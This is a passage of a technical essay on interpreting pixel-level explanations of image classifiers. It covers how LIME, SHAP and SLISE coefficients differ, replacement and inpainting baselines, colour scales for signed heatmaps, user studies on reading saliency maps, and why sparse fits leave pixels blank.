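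The result is good evidence that the coefficient w and the contribution w·x measure different things rather than a single true importance. The near-zero correlation probably overstates how much they differ for digits, though, because variables in the Lorenz system can be negative, which gives w·x the opposite sign to w. Pixels scaled to between 0 and 1 can't be negative, so their contributions either have the same sign as w or are zero.

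### What LIME's coefficients converge to

LIME and KernelSHAP don't have access to any w inside the classifier. They estimate keep-or-replace coefficients from its responses to masked copies. In *What does LIME really see in images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui derived the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. The general expression is complicated because of LIME's weights, but if every copy counts equally it reduces to

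β_j = 2 (E[f(x) | superpixel j kept] − E[f(x)])

where f is the classifier's output and E is the average over the random copies. Half the copies keep superpixel j, so this equals the average output when j is present minus the average output when it isn't.

The coefficient is therefore an average over images in which many other regions are also missing, and it can differ greatly from the effect of covering one region of the original. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when three particular superpixels are all present and 0 otherwise. Covering any one of them in the original image changes the output from 1 to 0. But only a quarter of the copies that keep a given one of the three also keep the other two, so each superpixel gets a coefficient of ¼.

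If the classifier is linear, this difference disappears and the limit is

β_j = Σ w_u (x_u − r_u)

where the sum runs over the pixels u in superpixel j. This holds whatever weights LIME gives the copies, because the output is then an exact linear function of the mask and any weighting recovers the same coefficients. KernelSHAP gives the same values for the same reason. Garreau and Mardaoui checked the formula on an MNIST digit, using a linear function whose weights increased towards one corner and a replacement value of zero. One superpixel lay in an area with high weights but contained only zeros, and LIME gave it a coefficient of zero, as predicted.

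By default, LIME replaces each superpixel with its own mean colour, so the differences from the mean add up to zero within a superpixel. The formula therefore gives a coefficient of zero when a linear classifier gives every pixel in the superpixel the same weight, even if the score depends heavily on how dark the superpixel is. The coefficient reflects only how well the weights match the pattern of light and dark inside the superpixel, and that pattern is usually faint.

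Summing over a superpixel also hides differences between its pixels. If the first two pixels of the three-pixel image form one superpixel, their mean is 0.5 and the coefficient is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. A reader can't tell from this coefficient that one pixel has a positive weight and the other a negative one.

A deep network has no single w to put into the formula, so Garreau and Mardaoui substituted the average gradient on the path between the replacement image and the original. This turns the sum into integrated gradients added up over each superpixel. They compared the top five superpixels by this measure with LIME's top five, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. On 1,000 small colour photographs, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for the deepest of the others. On 1,000 larger photographs,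 it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, compared with about 0.05 for a random choice.

An index of 0.35 means that the two lists typically share two or three of their five superpixels. The linear formula therefore matches LIME very closely on a very simple network but only roughly on a large one. Even where the lists overlapped, the coefficients were quite different.

### Grey energy in particle jets

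Grey isn't neutral in Björklund and colleagues' images of particle jets, even though it is halfway between black and white. Each pixel records the energy that passed through one part of a detector, and the network classifies the jet as coming from a quark or a gluon. Gluon jets usually contain more particles and spread more widely than quark jets, in which a few particles near the centre carry most of the energy.

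Suppose energy near the edge of the image suggests a gluon, and two neighbouring pixels there each have a raw-value coefficient of +1 for "gluon". One is empty, with a value of 0, and a particle has raised the other to 1. Grey replacement gives −0.5 for the empty pixel and +0.5 for the bright one. Both signs are correct, because an empty edge counts against a gluon. But the grey-replacement map depends on where the particles landed, so the rule that energy at the edge suggests a gluon is harder to see there than in the raw-value map, which shows +1 at both pixels.

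In the 2023 comparison, SLISE's map of a gluon jet fitted this physical picture, while the maps from LIME and from KernelSHAP with grey replacement did not. A version of SHAP that takes its replacement values from other jets in the dataset did better, but Björklund and colleagues still thought it described the physics less well than SLISE, because its only options for a pixel are to keep it or change it. They judged the maps by eye, although one of them is a particle physicist.

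Jet images have a natural zero, since a pixel has no energy when no particle hit it. Setting pixels to 0 would therefore remove particles, which makes more sense than painting them grey. But it would also lower the total energy, and a real collision conserves energy. Raw-value coefficients partly share this problem. SLISE fits them only to jets from a physical simulation, but reading one as "the effect of more energy here, with everything else the same" means imagining a jet that may be impossible.

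### The search for a neutral replacement

Sarpong and Commey treat the replacement value as part of the definition of a missing feature. Their survey lists common choices such as zeros, the dataset average, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. Methods that measure different quantities can be expected to disagree at least somewhat.

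Replacement can also shift all the coefficients in one direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across the dataset, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when it spared the central patches where tumours were most likely to be. If each black patch lowers the "tumour" score by about the same amount, every region's keep-or-replace coefficient rises by that amount, and irrelevant tissue appears to be evidence for a tumour.

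Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the classifier's outputs with a linear adjustment that takes little compute. They fit it so that predictions on masked images match those on the originals. On the brain scans, this improved the rankings from both LIME and SHAP, as measured by whether the top-ranked regions alone preserve the network's confidence. However, the new coefficients describe the network and the correction together. They also fit the correction partly to copies in which the mask covers the tumour, where a change of prediction would be reasonable.

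Another way to choose between maps is to remove the pixels that each one ranks highest and see how quickly the score falls. But this deletion test also needs a replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choice of replacement can decide the result even for a linear model. If removal means setting pixels to zero, the best possible ranking is by w·x. If it means adding random noise to them, the best ranking depends only on w, because a pixel's original value no longer affects how far the score moves. In the three-pixel image, removing the second pixel would lower the score most if the replacement were grey, but wouldn't change it if the replacement were white.

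The same thing happened with a real network. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking changed considerably depending on the replacement used. This weakens any claim that one kind of map is simply more faithful than another. The same criticism applies to the test on jets in which Björklund and colleagues inverted pixels.

Picard and colleagues also gave the network images made entirely of replacement content. For most types of replacement, the network still confidently predicted some class, so a patch that looks empty to a person can contain evidence for the network. To avoid this, they compute a replacement image for each network, adjusting it until the activations in the second-to-last layer are close to zero. These images look very different across networks, which suggests that no single colour is neutral for all of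 them.

### Filling the gap with a realistic picture

In July 2026, Lindl and colleagues introduced LILI, which keeps LIME's superpixels, weights and regression but changes how it creates the altered copies. It fills the masked superpixels using LaMa, an inpainting network that generates plausible content based on the surroundings.

They were motivated by cases such as a photograph of a sticking plaster (ImageNet's "band-aid" class). They tried eight simple replacements, including black, the superpixel's mean colour, the mean colour of its neighbours and the median colour at the image border. None of the eight made LIME rank the plaster as the most important region, but LILI did. Simple replacements tend to fail when the new colour is close to the old one, or when the outline of the patch still reveals the object.

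Inpainting has a similar problem with outlines, because superpixels often miss a thin rim of the object and LaMa can rebuild the whole object from it. In one photograph, LaMa painted three rose hips back into the gap. Lindl and colleagues therefore added a margin of 0, 3, 5 or 8 pixels to each mask. With the 8-pixel margin, the rose hips disappeared.

LILI was compared with ordinary LIME and with LIME-G, an earlier version that uses an older inpainting network called DeepFill. The comparison used the InceptionV3 classifier and ImageNet photographs. The Fréchet inception distance measured realism by comparing a network's internal activations on real and altered images, with a lower distance meaning more realistic images. The distance was calculated from 10,000 photographs and five altered copies of each.

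| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Mean colour | DeepFill | LaMa |
| Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Best mean saliency score (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
| Agreement between repeated runs (1 is perfect) | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7–9.2 | 12.1–12.6 |

The saliency score is computed by cropping the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the highlighted regions and running the classifier on the crop. A small crop that the classifier still recognises gets a low score. On 100 photographs, LILI did best with a 3-pixel margin. Its advantage over LIME was modest, equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability. With an 8-pixel margin, LILI's average score was only slightly better than LIME's.

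DeepFill's copies were less realistic by the Fréchet measure than copies filled with plain patches of mean colour, yet LIME-G's saliency scores were slightly better than LIME's. Realism, at least as measured here, is therefore not a reliable guide to the quality of the explanation. The saliency score measures only whether the highlighted regions are in the right place, so it provides no evidence about the signs or sizes of the coefficients.

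With inpainting, the replacement value r differs from pixel to pixel and depends on what else the mask covers. Lindl and colleagues suggest that this is one reason LILI's explanations vary more between runs than LIME's. Inpainting also changes the meaning of a coefficient, which now compares a region with what the inpainting network would put there. The empty middle of a handwritten 2 would probably get a coefficient near zero, because a good inpainting network would fill it with blank paper.

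Picard and colleagues raise a more serious version of this problem. A classifier might recognise huskies by the snow behind them. An inpainting network would replace masked snow with more snow, so the score would hardly change and the snow would get a coefficient near zero. The network would also replace the dog with snow, which could raise the score for "husky" and give the dog a negative coefficient.

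## How colour shows direction and size

To draw a pixel map of any kind of coefficient, the software turns each signed number into a colour. It usually gives each sign its own hue, such as purple for positive and orange for negative, and makes the hue more saturated (more vivid) as the coefficient's absolute value increases. Zero gets a neutral colour, normally white. Designers call this a diverging palette.

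There is no standard for which hue means which sign. Red can mean either support for a class or opposition to it, and a reader who guesses wrong will get every sign in the map backwards. In *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests saliency methods on artificial images, red is positive, blue is negative and white is zero. *LIMEcraft* (2021), a tool that lets people choose their own superpixels, follows LIME in using green for positive and red for negative. *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (2020) also uses LIME, but shows supporting regions in blue and opposing regions in red.

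### Reading the map of the 2

The SLISE map of the handwritten 2 shows raw-value coefficients, so each colour indicates how ink at that position would affect the classification. Purple means a black pixel supports "2", and orange means a black pixel opposes it. For white pixels, the colours mean the opposite.

| | Ink at this pixel | No ink at this pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | Supports "2" | Opposes "2" |
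| Orange | Opposes "2" | Supports "2" |

Readers therefore need to know where the digit has ink to read the map. In 2019, Björklund and colleagues drew the digit on top of the colours. Their 2023 version puts the purple and orange pixels in separate panels beside the digit.

The most striking feature is the solid purple band along the bottom. Most other digits have no long horizontal line there, so ink in that area is good evidence for a 2, and this digit has plenty of it. The other main feature is the orange area in the middle, which the 2019 paper places towards the left. Most 2s, including this one, are empty there, so the orange area counts in favour of "2" for this image, which is the opposite of what reading orange simply as "evidence against" would suggest.

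The two areas also help separate 2s from similar digits. Björklund and colleagues point out that 3s and 5s also have a fairly straight line at the bottom but lack the empty space in the middle. The surrogate raises the scores of 3s and 5s for the ink at the bottom and lowers them for the ink in the middle.

The map also has a small orange area at the bottom. A 2 with a straight base would have ink there, which would slightly lower its score, so the map doesn't suit every 2.

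The colours depend on which digits the surrogate distinguishes. When Björklund and colleagues used only 2s and 3s, the left side of the map faded because both digits have little ink there. The emphasis moved to places where they differ, such as the centre and right, where 3s have more ink. In the 2019 version of this comparison, the purple band at the bottom split in two because the bottom curve of a 3 overlaps part of it. A caption with only "why this is a 2" omits which digits the 2 is compared with.

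To test their reading of the map, Björklund and colleagues drew an image containing only a horizontal line at the bottom. The network gave it a 66.3% probability of being a 2 and a 25.5% probability of being a 6. This is good evidence that the network responds to ink along the bottom. However, the image also leaves the middle empty, so the test can't show how much each area contributed. The image is also unlike any real digit, and SLISE was designed to avoid relying on such images.

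### The same purple in LIME and SHAP maps

The 2023 paper also shows LIME and SHAP maps of a digit in the same purple and orange, but in those maps the colours represent coefficients for keeping a pixel rather than replacing it. Purple means that the pixel's current value supports the class, whether that value is black or white. Orange means that changing the pixel would increase support for the class. If the empty middle of a 2 supports "2", it is orange in the SLISE map and purple in the LIME and SHAP maps.

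The table shows the difference for the three-pixel example from the previous section, where the pixels are black, white and black, and the score is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0x₃. The colours come from dividing each set of coefficients by its largest absolute value, so 100% is the most saturated colour.

| | Pixel 1 (black) | Pixel 2 (white) | Pixel 3 (black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-value coefficients (2, −3, 0) | Purple, 67% | Orange, 100% | White |
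| Contributions (2, 0, 0) | Purple, 100% | White | White |
| Keep or replace with grey (1, 1.5, 0) | Purple, 67% | Purple, 100% | White |

The second pixel is orange, white or purple, depending on the row. Blackening it would lower the score from 2 to −1, but someone who read purple in the grey-replacement map as they would in a SLISE map would expect the score to rise.

The raw-value map and the grey-replacement map have the same saturation at every pixel and differ only in hue at the white pixel. If the classifier is linear, the saturations match for any purely black and white image, because dividing by the maximum removes the factor of a half between the two kinds of coefficient. Swapping purple and orange wherever the image is white then turns one map into the other. With a real network, the methods also estimate different coefficients, so this swap would not make the maps identical.

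### Scaling and clipping

In the SLISE map, saturation shows the size of a coefficient relative to the others in the same map, but not the overall size of the coefficients. For example, dividing each pair by its maximum turns both (0.02, −0.01) and (2, −1) into (1, −0.5), so their maps look identical. If the coefficients are changes in the logit, the strongest pixel in the first map multiplies the odds by about 1.02, and the strongest pixel in the second by about 7.4.

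A shared scale solves this. Dividing both maps by 2 turns the first into (0.01, −0.005), which is almost blank. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) uses one scale for two LIME heatmaps, although it notes that only the ratios among the coefficients matter. That is reasonable for ranking regions within one explanation, but ratios don't show whether an effect is large enough to be important. A shared scale works only if both maps use the same units.

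Two other scaling choices can distort the signs. If the software scales positive and negative coefficients separately, (2, −1) becomes one fully saturated purple pixel and one fully saturated orange pixel, so the opposing evidence looks as strong as the supporting evidence. If the software stretches a diverging palette from the lowest value to the highest, the neutral colour falls at 0.5, halfway between −1 and 2, and every pixel with a coefficient of zero appears pale orange. To keep zero neutral, the scale has to extend equally far from zero in both directions.

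One very large coefficient can also make the rest of the map look blank. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, measured this on a photograph of a fireboat, using integrated gradients. The 500 strongest pixels, roughly the only ones visible with ordinary scaling, accounted for 7.7% of the total attribution. Across 63 images and three gradient-based methods, it took about 150,000 of a million pixels to cover 80% of the total.

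The usual remedy is clipping, which gives every value above some limit the same maximum colour. In the fireboat map, the strongest pixel was about 25 times as strong as the weakest of the pixels needed to cover 75% of the total. The weaker pixel had a brightness of about 10 out of 255 and looked black. Clipping the top 1% of pixels reduced the ratio to 5 and raised the weaker pixel's brightness to about 50, which is visible. However, clipping also makes the top 1% all look equally important.

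Sundararajan and colleagues then asked five ophthalmologists to compare displays of the same numbers on retinal images, with two of the five judging each image. On 87 images, the doctors preferred the unclipped map to the clipped one by about two to one. They more often said that the unclipped map missed important features and that the clipped one highlighted irrelevant ones, so display settings alone can change which features experts think a map has missed. On another 51 images, they preferred outlines around the important regions to clipped colours, again by about two to one. The experiment measured the doctors' preferences, not their diagnostic accuracy, and a different clipping limit might have done better.

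A numbered colour bar shows the scale. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend labelling the map with the class, the prediction score and the meaning of any colours for positive and negative values. For a linear surrogate, the label should also state whether the coefficients are raw-value or keep-or-replace, since the colours can't show this.

### Colour photographs

A pixel in a colour photograph has three raw-value coefficients, one each for red, green and blue, but a map can usually show only one colour per position. Björklund and colleagues mention this as an obstacle to using SLISE directly on colour images.

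Suppose the coefficients at one pixel are (0.4, −0.4, 0). Adding them gives 0, so the pixel is blank. Taking the largest absolute value, as Ayyar and colleagues describe for gradient maps, gives 0.4, so the pixel is strongly coloured but the sign is lost. The sum is the effect of brightening the pixel by raising all three channels by one unit. The maximum is the size of the effect of changing only the most influential channel by one unit. Neither number shows that turning the pixel from pure green to pure red would raise the score by 0.8.

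The choice between adding the channels and taking their maximum can also reverse the ranking of two pixels. A pixel with coefficients (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a sum of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.1, so it ranks above the first pixel by sum and below it by maximum. Drawing a separate signed map for each channel keeps all the information, but the reader then has to combine three pictures.

Contributions and keep-or-replace coefficients can be added across channels without this problem. Replacing a pixel replaces all three channels at once, so its total effect in a linear formula is the sum of the three channel effects. With the coefficients above, a pure red pixel gets 0.4 when the replacement is black, and a pure green one gets −0.4. LIME therefore needs only one coefficient per superpixel, even for a colour photograph.

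### Software defaults

Many LIME pictures don't show the sign or size of the coefficients. The suggested display in the standard LIME software shows only the superpixels with the highest coefficients, and the user decides how many. Other packages use different rules.

- **lime for R.** The plotting function, described in lime's *Display image explanations as superpixel areas*, leaves out superpixels whose coefficients are below 0.02 in absolute value. It outlines and tints supporting areas in blue. It can show opposing areas in red, but hides them by default.
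- **VisuaLIME.** In VisuaLIME's *High-level interface*, the default is to colour superpixels green, starting with the highest coefficient, until they cover about 20% of the image. Negative superpixels stay uncoloured unless the user picks a colour for them.
- **A MATLAB example.** MathWorks' *Explainable AI* sets negative coefficients to zero, blurs the result and lays it over the photograph in a rainbow palette called jet, with a colour bar.

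Suppose an image has five superpixels of equal area, with coefficients of 0.30, 0.03, 0.01, 0 and −0.25. If we ignore the blur, the displays would be as follows.

| Coefficient | Diverging palette | lime for R | VisuaLIME | MATLAB example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Strong purple | Blue | Green | Dark red |
| 0.03 | Very pale purple | Blue | Unmarked | Blue |
| 0.01 | Almost white | Unmarked | Unmarked | Dark blue |
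| 0 | White | Unmarked | Unmarked | Dark blue |
| −0.25 | Strong orange | Unmarked | Unmarked | Dark blue |

Only the diverging palette shows that one region opposes the class almost as strongly as another supports it. The R package gives 0.30 and 0.03 the same blue, although the first is ten times the second. In the MATLAB example, the region that most strongly opposes the class looks the same as a region with no effect.

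If every coefficient were a hundred times smaller, the R package would mark nothing, because its threshold is a fixed number. VisuaLIME would produce the same picture, because its limit is a share of the image's area. The colours in the MATLAB example would also stay the same, but the numbers on the colour bar would shrink. When the user asks for both colours, VisuaLIME divides the coloured area evenly between positive and negative superpixels, so a small amount of opposing evidence can take up as much space as a large amount of supporting evidence.

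Blurring smooths the picture, but along superpixel borders it creates colours that match no coefficient. According to the code in the MATLAB example, this step isn't part of the official LIME software. TruLens' *Visualization Methods* documents similar heatmap defaults of blurring, the jet palette and 50% opacity. Blurring is riskier for a signed map with one coefficient per pixel, because neighbouring positive and negative pixels partly cancel out.

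### Rainbow and diverging palettes

The jet palette runs from blue at the lowest value, through yellow-green in the middle, to red at the highest. Ayyar and colleagues use it for scores between 0 and 1 because it is popular and, in their view, easy to understand. Colour researchers mostly advise against rainbow palettes such as jet. *Good Colour Maps* (2015) explains that their lightness rises and falls along the scale, which can confuse viewers about which colours represent higher values. Yellow is lighter than the colours on either side of it, so a middle value can stand out more than a high one.

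The usual advice for unsigned scores is to change lightness steadily in one direction. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) traces this advice to early work on perception and explains that it prevents boundaries from appearing where the data have none. A diverging palette deliberately departs from it by being lightest at zero and getting darker in both directions, so that lightness shows size and hue shows sign. A black and white printout of such a map therefore still shows which coefficients are large, but not which are negative.

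*Good Colour Maps* also reports a partial defence of rainbow colour maps by the cartographer Cynthia Brewer, who argues that they can work as diverging palettes if yellow marks the reference point. On a signed pixel map that point would be zero, so pixels with no effect would be yellow. This would be a poor choice for a sparse map, which might then be mostly yellow.

Colour-blind readers are more likely to miss hue than any other part of the encoding. The most common forms of colour blindness make red and green hard to tell apart, so LIME's green and red are a poor choice for showing sign. Purple and orange are usually easier to distinguish because they also differ in how blue or yellow they look.

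But choosing a palette designed for colour-blind people may not be enough. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed heatmaps to 455 people recruited online. Of these, 78 reported a visual impairment, including 55 with colour blindness. Each participant saw 16 images with heatmaps from one method (LIME or one of two others) and judged whether the classifier's prediction was correct. The heatmaps used three palettes: blue-white-red, a softer blue-to-red palette called Coolwarm, and Cividis, which was designed for people with colour vision deficiency.

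People with impairments were about as accurate as the others, but found the task harder and felt less confident. The gap between the groups in how efficient they felt was 0.25 with blue-white-red, 0.52 with Cividis and 0.69 with Coolwarm, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum. The Cividis gap may be larger than the blue-white-red one because Cividis gets steadily lighter from dark blue to yellow, so zero on a signed map is a mid-grey that doesn't stand out. This doesn't explain the even larger gap with Coolwarm, which does have a pale middle. The impaired group was small and mixed, so the study is better evidence that palettes need testing than that blue-white-red is best.

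### How well people read the maps

Average accuracy in Labarta and colleagues' experiment was 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet average confidence was 73%. They report no significant difference in accuracy between palettes, but the tests they list compare people with and without impairments under each palette instead of comparing the palettes directly. With accuracy this close to chance, the experiment was unlikely to reveal an advantage for a better palette. The task was also hard with any heatmap, since a network can use the right part of an image and still choose the wrong class.

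People seem to find questions about sign difficult even when there is no image to interpret. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested 546 people in two experiments on charts explaining predicted house prices. Some questions asked which features mattered most, and others whether a feature's effect was positive or negative. In the first experiment, their statistical model implies that a typical participant using a bar chart would answer about 87% of the basic questions correctly, but only 44% of those about sign. The wording may explain part of the gap, because scores on two of the harder questions were surprisingly low.

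SHAP's charts use red for positive and blue for negative. Collaris and colleagues note that this reverses the common palettes in ColorBrewer, a popular collection of colour schemes, and might cause mistakes. Their second experiment changed the reading order of one chart type and the side on which another showed positive effects, but overall accuracy did not noticeably improve. Across both experiments, people who said they knew more about AI did slightly worse. These findings come from charts with labelled features, so they are only indirect evidence about pixel maps, where readers also have to work out what each position represents.

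Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, found that the type of display significantly affected people's judgments of whether an unsigned saliency map matched the object in a photograph. They compared heatmaps, contour lines and masks that showed or hid each pixel. People were more willing to accept a map that spilled over the edges of the object than one that covered only part of it. They also responded more favourably when most of the map's values were near the minimum or maximum. A LIME picture that marks a few whole superpixels in one colour has this all-or-nothing look, so it may seem more convincing than the coefficients justify.

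In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network, in a setting where the researchers knew the approximate answer. In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no significant difference between the concepts or chose the wrong one. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found some benefits but more cases with no effect. The maps also tended to make people believe the AI was right, even when it was wrong.

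Saliency maps reliably direct attention. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw the maps were much more likely to mention highlighted parts, such as an animal's legs, tail or belly, when explaining a classifier's behaviour. People who saw no maps more often mentioned colour and background. These can also affect a classifier, but they are hard to highlight at any one position.

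## What a blank pixel means

A white pixel on a signed map has a coefficient of zero, or one too small to see. The network's output may not depend on that pixel at all. But a fit also gives zeros to pixels whose effect is too weak to justify the penalty, pixels that duplicate a neighbour, pixels that never vary in the data, and pixels whose effects cancel out across images. All of these look the same on the map, and so do pixels that the display software hides.

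### Effects below the threshold

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, give an exact formula for the simplest case, an orthonormal design. This is a dataset in which no two variables are correlated and the squares of each variable's values add up to 1. If least squares would give a variable the coefficient w, the lasso gives it

sign(w) · max(|w| − t, 0)

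where the threshold t is half the strength of the L1 penalty. This is called soft thresholding. Every coefficient moves towards zero by t, and any coefficient smaller than t becomes exactly zero.

Suppose t is 0.02, one pixel has a weight of 0.5, and a hundred others have a weight of 0.01 each. The strong pixel's weight shrinks to 0.48, and the weak pixels' weights all become zero. Raising all hundred weak pixels by one unit would change the network's score by 1.0, twice as much as raising the strong pixel by one unit, but the map shows only the strong pixel.

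The map is a reasonable summary of this dataset. The pixels are uncorrelated, so the effects of the hundred weak ones mostly offset each other. Dropping them all adds 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, while dropping the strong pixel would add 0.25. The map is misleading only for images in which all hundred pixels change together.

In real images, nearby pixels often change together, which makes a group of weak pixels more likely to keep some weight. If the hundred pixels had identical values in every image, they would act as one variable with a weight of 1.0, and the lasso would keep a total of 0.98 but would not determine how to divide it among the pixels.

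In an orthonormal design, ridge regression divides every coefficient by the same number, so it never sets the weak ones to exactly zero. Each weak pixel would still have only a fiftieth of the strong pixel's coefficient, so on a map scaled to the strongest pixel it would have 2% saturation and look white.

The threshold works differently in SLISE because the loss depends mainly on how many images the surrogate fits. Björklund and colleagues made their map of the handwritten 2 with a tolerance of 0.6, an L1 penalty of 2 and an L2 penalty of 4. Suppose the surrogate fits every image in its subset exactly and one pixel has a coefficient of 0.3. Setting this coefficient to zero creates errors of at most 0.3, which is within the tolerance, so no image leaves the subset. The residual term rises by at most 0.09, while the penalties fall by 2 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.3² = 0.96. The pixel therefore goes blank,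 even though turning it from white to black would multiply the odds of "2" by about 1.35. Only a limited number of pixels can go blank this way, because their errors add up and eventually push images out of the subset.

The lasso can also leave pixels blank regardless of the size of their effects. Zou and Hastie point out that when variables outnumber observations, it keeps at most as many variables as there are observations. A lasso fitted to 500 images would leave at least 172 of the 672 EMNIST pixels blank, even if the network used all of them.

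### Two pixels that always match

Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, have the same value in every image, and the network's score is 2x₁. A linear surrogate matches the network perfectly on these images whenever its coefficients for the two pixels add up to 2.

| Coefficients | L1 penalty (sum of absolute values) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 |
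| (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so it doesn't favour any of them in the lasso. The L2 penalty is smallest for (1, 1), so ridge colours both pixels equally. (Both penalties also shrink the total slightly below 2, which the table doesn't show.) Zou and Hastie prove more generally that ridge and other strictly convex penalties give identical variables identical coefficients, while the lasso allows any split.

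If the software happens to return (0, 2), the map is blank at the only pixel the network uses and coloured at one it ignores. The ridge map colours the pixel the network uses, but it halves that pixel's coefficient and also colours the unused one. No penalty can fix this, because the two pixels are indistinguishable in the data.

Masking the pixels independently would separate their effects. If both pixels start black, replacing the first with white lowers the score from 2 to 0, while replacing the second leaves it at 2. The keep-or-replace coefficients are therefore (2, 0). The masks have to cover single pixels, though, because LIME's superpixels would probably put both in the same region.

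Neighbouring pixels in real images are usually similar but not identical, so the lasso typically has a single best answer, but small details of the data can determine which one. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) describes the lasso's choice among highly correlated variables as fairly arbitrary, and notes that small changes in the training data lead to different selections. *Random lasso* (2011) makes use of this instability. The lasso should select different members of a correlated group when it is fitted to several datasets from the same source, so combining the selections should recover most or all of the important ones. An analyst could check a pixel map in a similar way by refitting the surrogate to another sample of images. If a pixel that was blank in the first map is coloured in the second, the first blank is poor evidence that the network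 ignores that pixel.

Zou and Hastie introduced the elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to the lasso. They proved an upper bound on the gap between the coefficients of two standardised variables when those coefficients have the same sign. The bound is proportional to √(2(1−ρ))/λ₂, where ρ is the variables' correlation and λ₂ is the strength of the ridge penalty. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the bound by about two thirds, and doubling λ₂ halves it.

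This is why Björklund and colleagues added a ridge penalty when they applied SLISE to images. They also considered sparsity less important there because they show the coefficients as a picture instead of a list. The purple band under the 2 is probably solid partly because the ridge penalty spreads weight over pixels that tend to be dark together. The band is good evidence that ink in that area raises the score, but weaker evidence that the network responds to every pixel in it.

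### Pixels that never vary

The 112 EMNIST positions that SLISE leaves out are blank because their effects can't be estimated from the data. Suppose a black pixel in the top left corner would add 5 to the network's logit for "2". Every image in the dataset is white there, so any coefficient for that pixel fits equally well. A penalised fit would set the coefficient to zero, and SLISE removes the pixel before fitting, which has the same effect on the map. But a speck of dirt in that corner of a scanned digit would multiply the odds of "2" by about 150.

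A pixel that varies in the full dataset but not in the subset of images that SLISE fits is blank too.

Sometimes the analyst excludes variables that do vary. To explain the classification of a film review, Björklund and colleagues gave SLISE only the words that appeared in that review. This keeps the explanation short, but an absent word can't receive a coefficient, even if its absence affected the result. Doing the same for a handwritten digit would mean considering only pixels with ink, which would exclude the empty middle of the 2.

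### Effects that cancel

A pixel can also affect the network's score on every image and still get a coefficient of zero. Suppose the four combinations of two pixels' values are equally common, and the score depends on them as follows:

| | Second pixel white | Second pixel black |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel white | 0 | 0 |
| First pixel black | −1 | 1 |

Changing the first pixel always changes the score by 1, but the direction depends on the second pixel. The average score is 0 whether the first pixel is white or black, so least squares gives it a coefficient of 0. The average is −0.5 when the second pixel is white and 0.5 when it is black, so the second pixel gets a coefficient of 1. The map therefore leaves the first pixel blank and colours the second, even though changing the second pixel affects the score in only half of the images.

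SLISE, by contrast, can leave a pixel blank even when changing it would change the explained image's score. Suppose the explained image has two black pixels, the tolerance is small and the L1 penalty is weak. SLISE can then choose coefficients of about 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. These match the network on three of the four combinations of black and white, and no formula matches as many at a lower penalty. SLISE drops the images in which only the first pixel is black. The second pixel is blank because its coefficient is 0, although turning it white would lower the explained image's score from 1 to −1.

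Effects can also cancel within a LIME superpixel, so a region with strong effects in both directions can end up blank.

### Why ask for sparsity at all?

The main reason to use a sparse formula is that it is easier to read, although Björklund and colleagues note that it may match the classifier less closely. Also, if most of the true coefficients are zero, a method that assumes this can estimate the rest from fewer runs of the classifier. Neither reason requires the formula's terms to be single pixels.

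Luo, Barut and Jin (2021), in *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, add random noise to an image and fit a linear formula to the changes in the classifier's output. They apply sparsity to the differences between neighbouring pixels' coefficients, using a total variation penalty that sums the absolute values of those differences. The penalty favours maps made of flat patches over isolated dots.

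With the penalty, the number of classifier runs needed provably grows in proportion to s√N, where N is the number of pixels and s is the number of pairs of neighbouring pixels whose coefficients differ. Without it, the number grows in proportion to N. If the true map of a 224 × 224 image is a single 5 × 5 square, s is 20, so s√N is 4,480, while N is 50,176. These figures leave out constants and a logarithmic factor, so they are not the actual numbers of runs needed.

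The penalty made the maps easier to read but hardly changed how well they identified influential areas. Luo and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet photographs by masking each image, starting with the parts the map ranked as most important, until the classifier's top prediction changed. With black masking, they had to mask an average of 5.6% of the image with the penalty and 6.2% without it. With a milder kind of masking, the averages were 17.0% and 16.3%.

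The theorem guarantees the map only up to a constant shift, because adding the same number to every coefficient leaves the differences between them unchanged. A coefficient of zero therefore does not necessarily mean that the pixel has no effect, although Luo and colleagues found almost no shift in their experiments.

### A sparse and smooth mask

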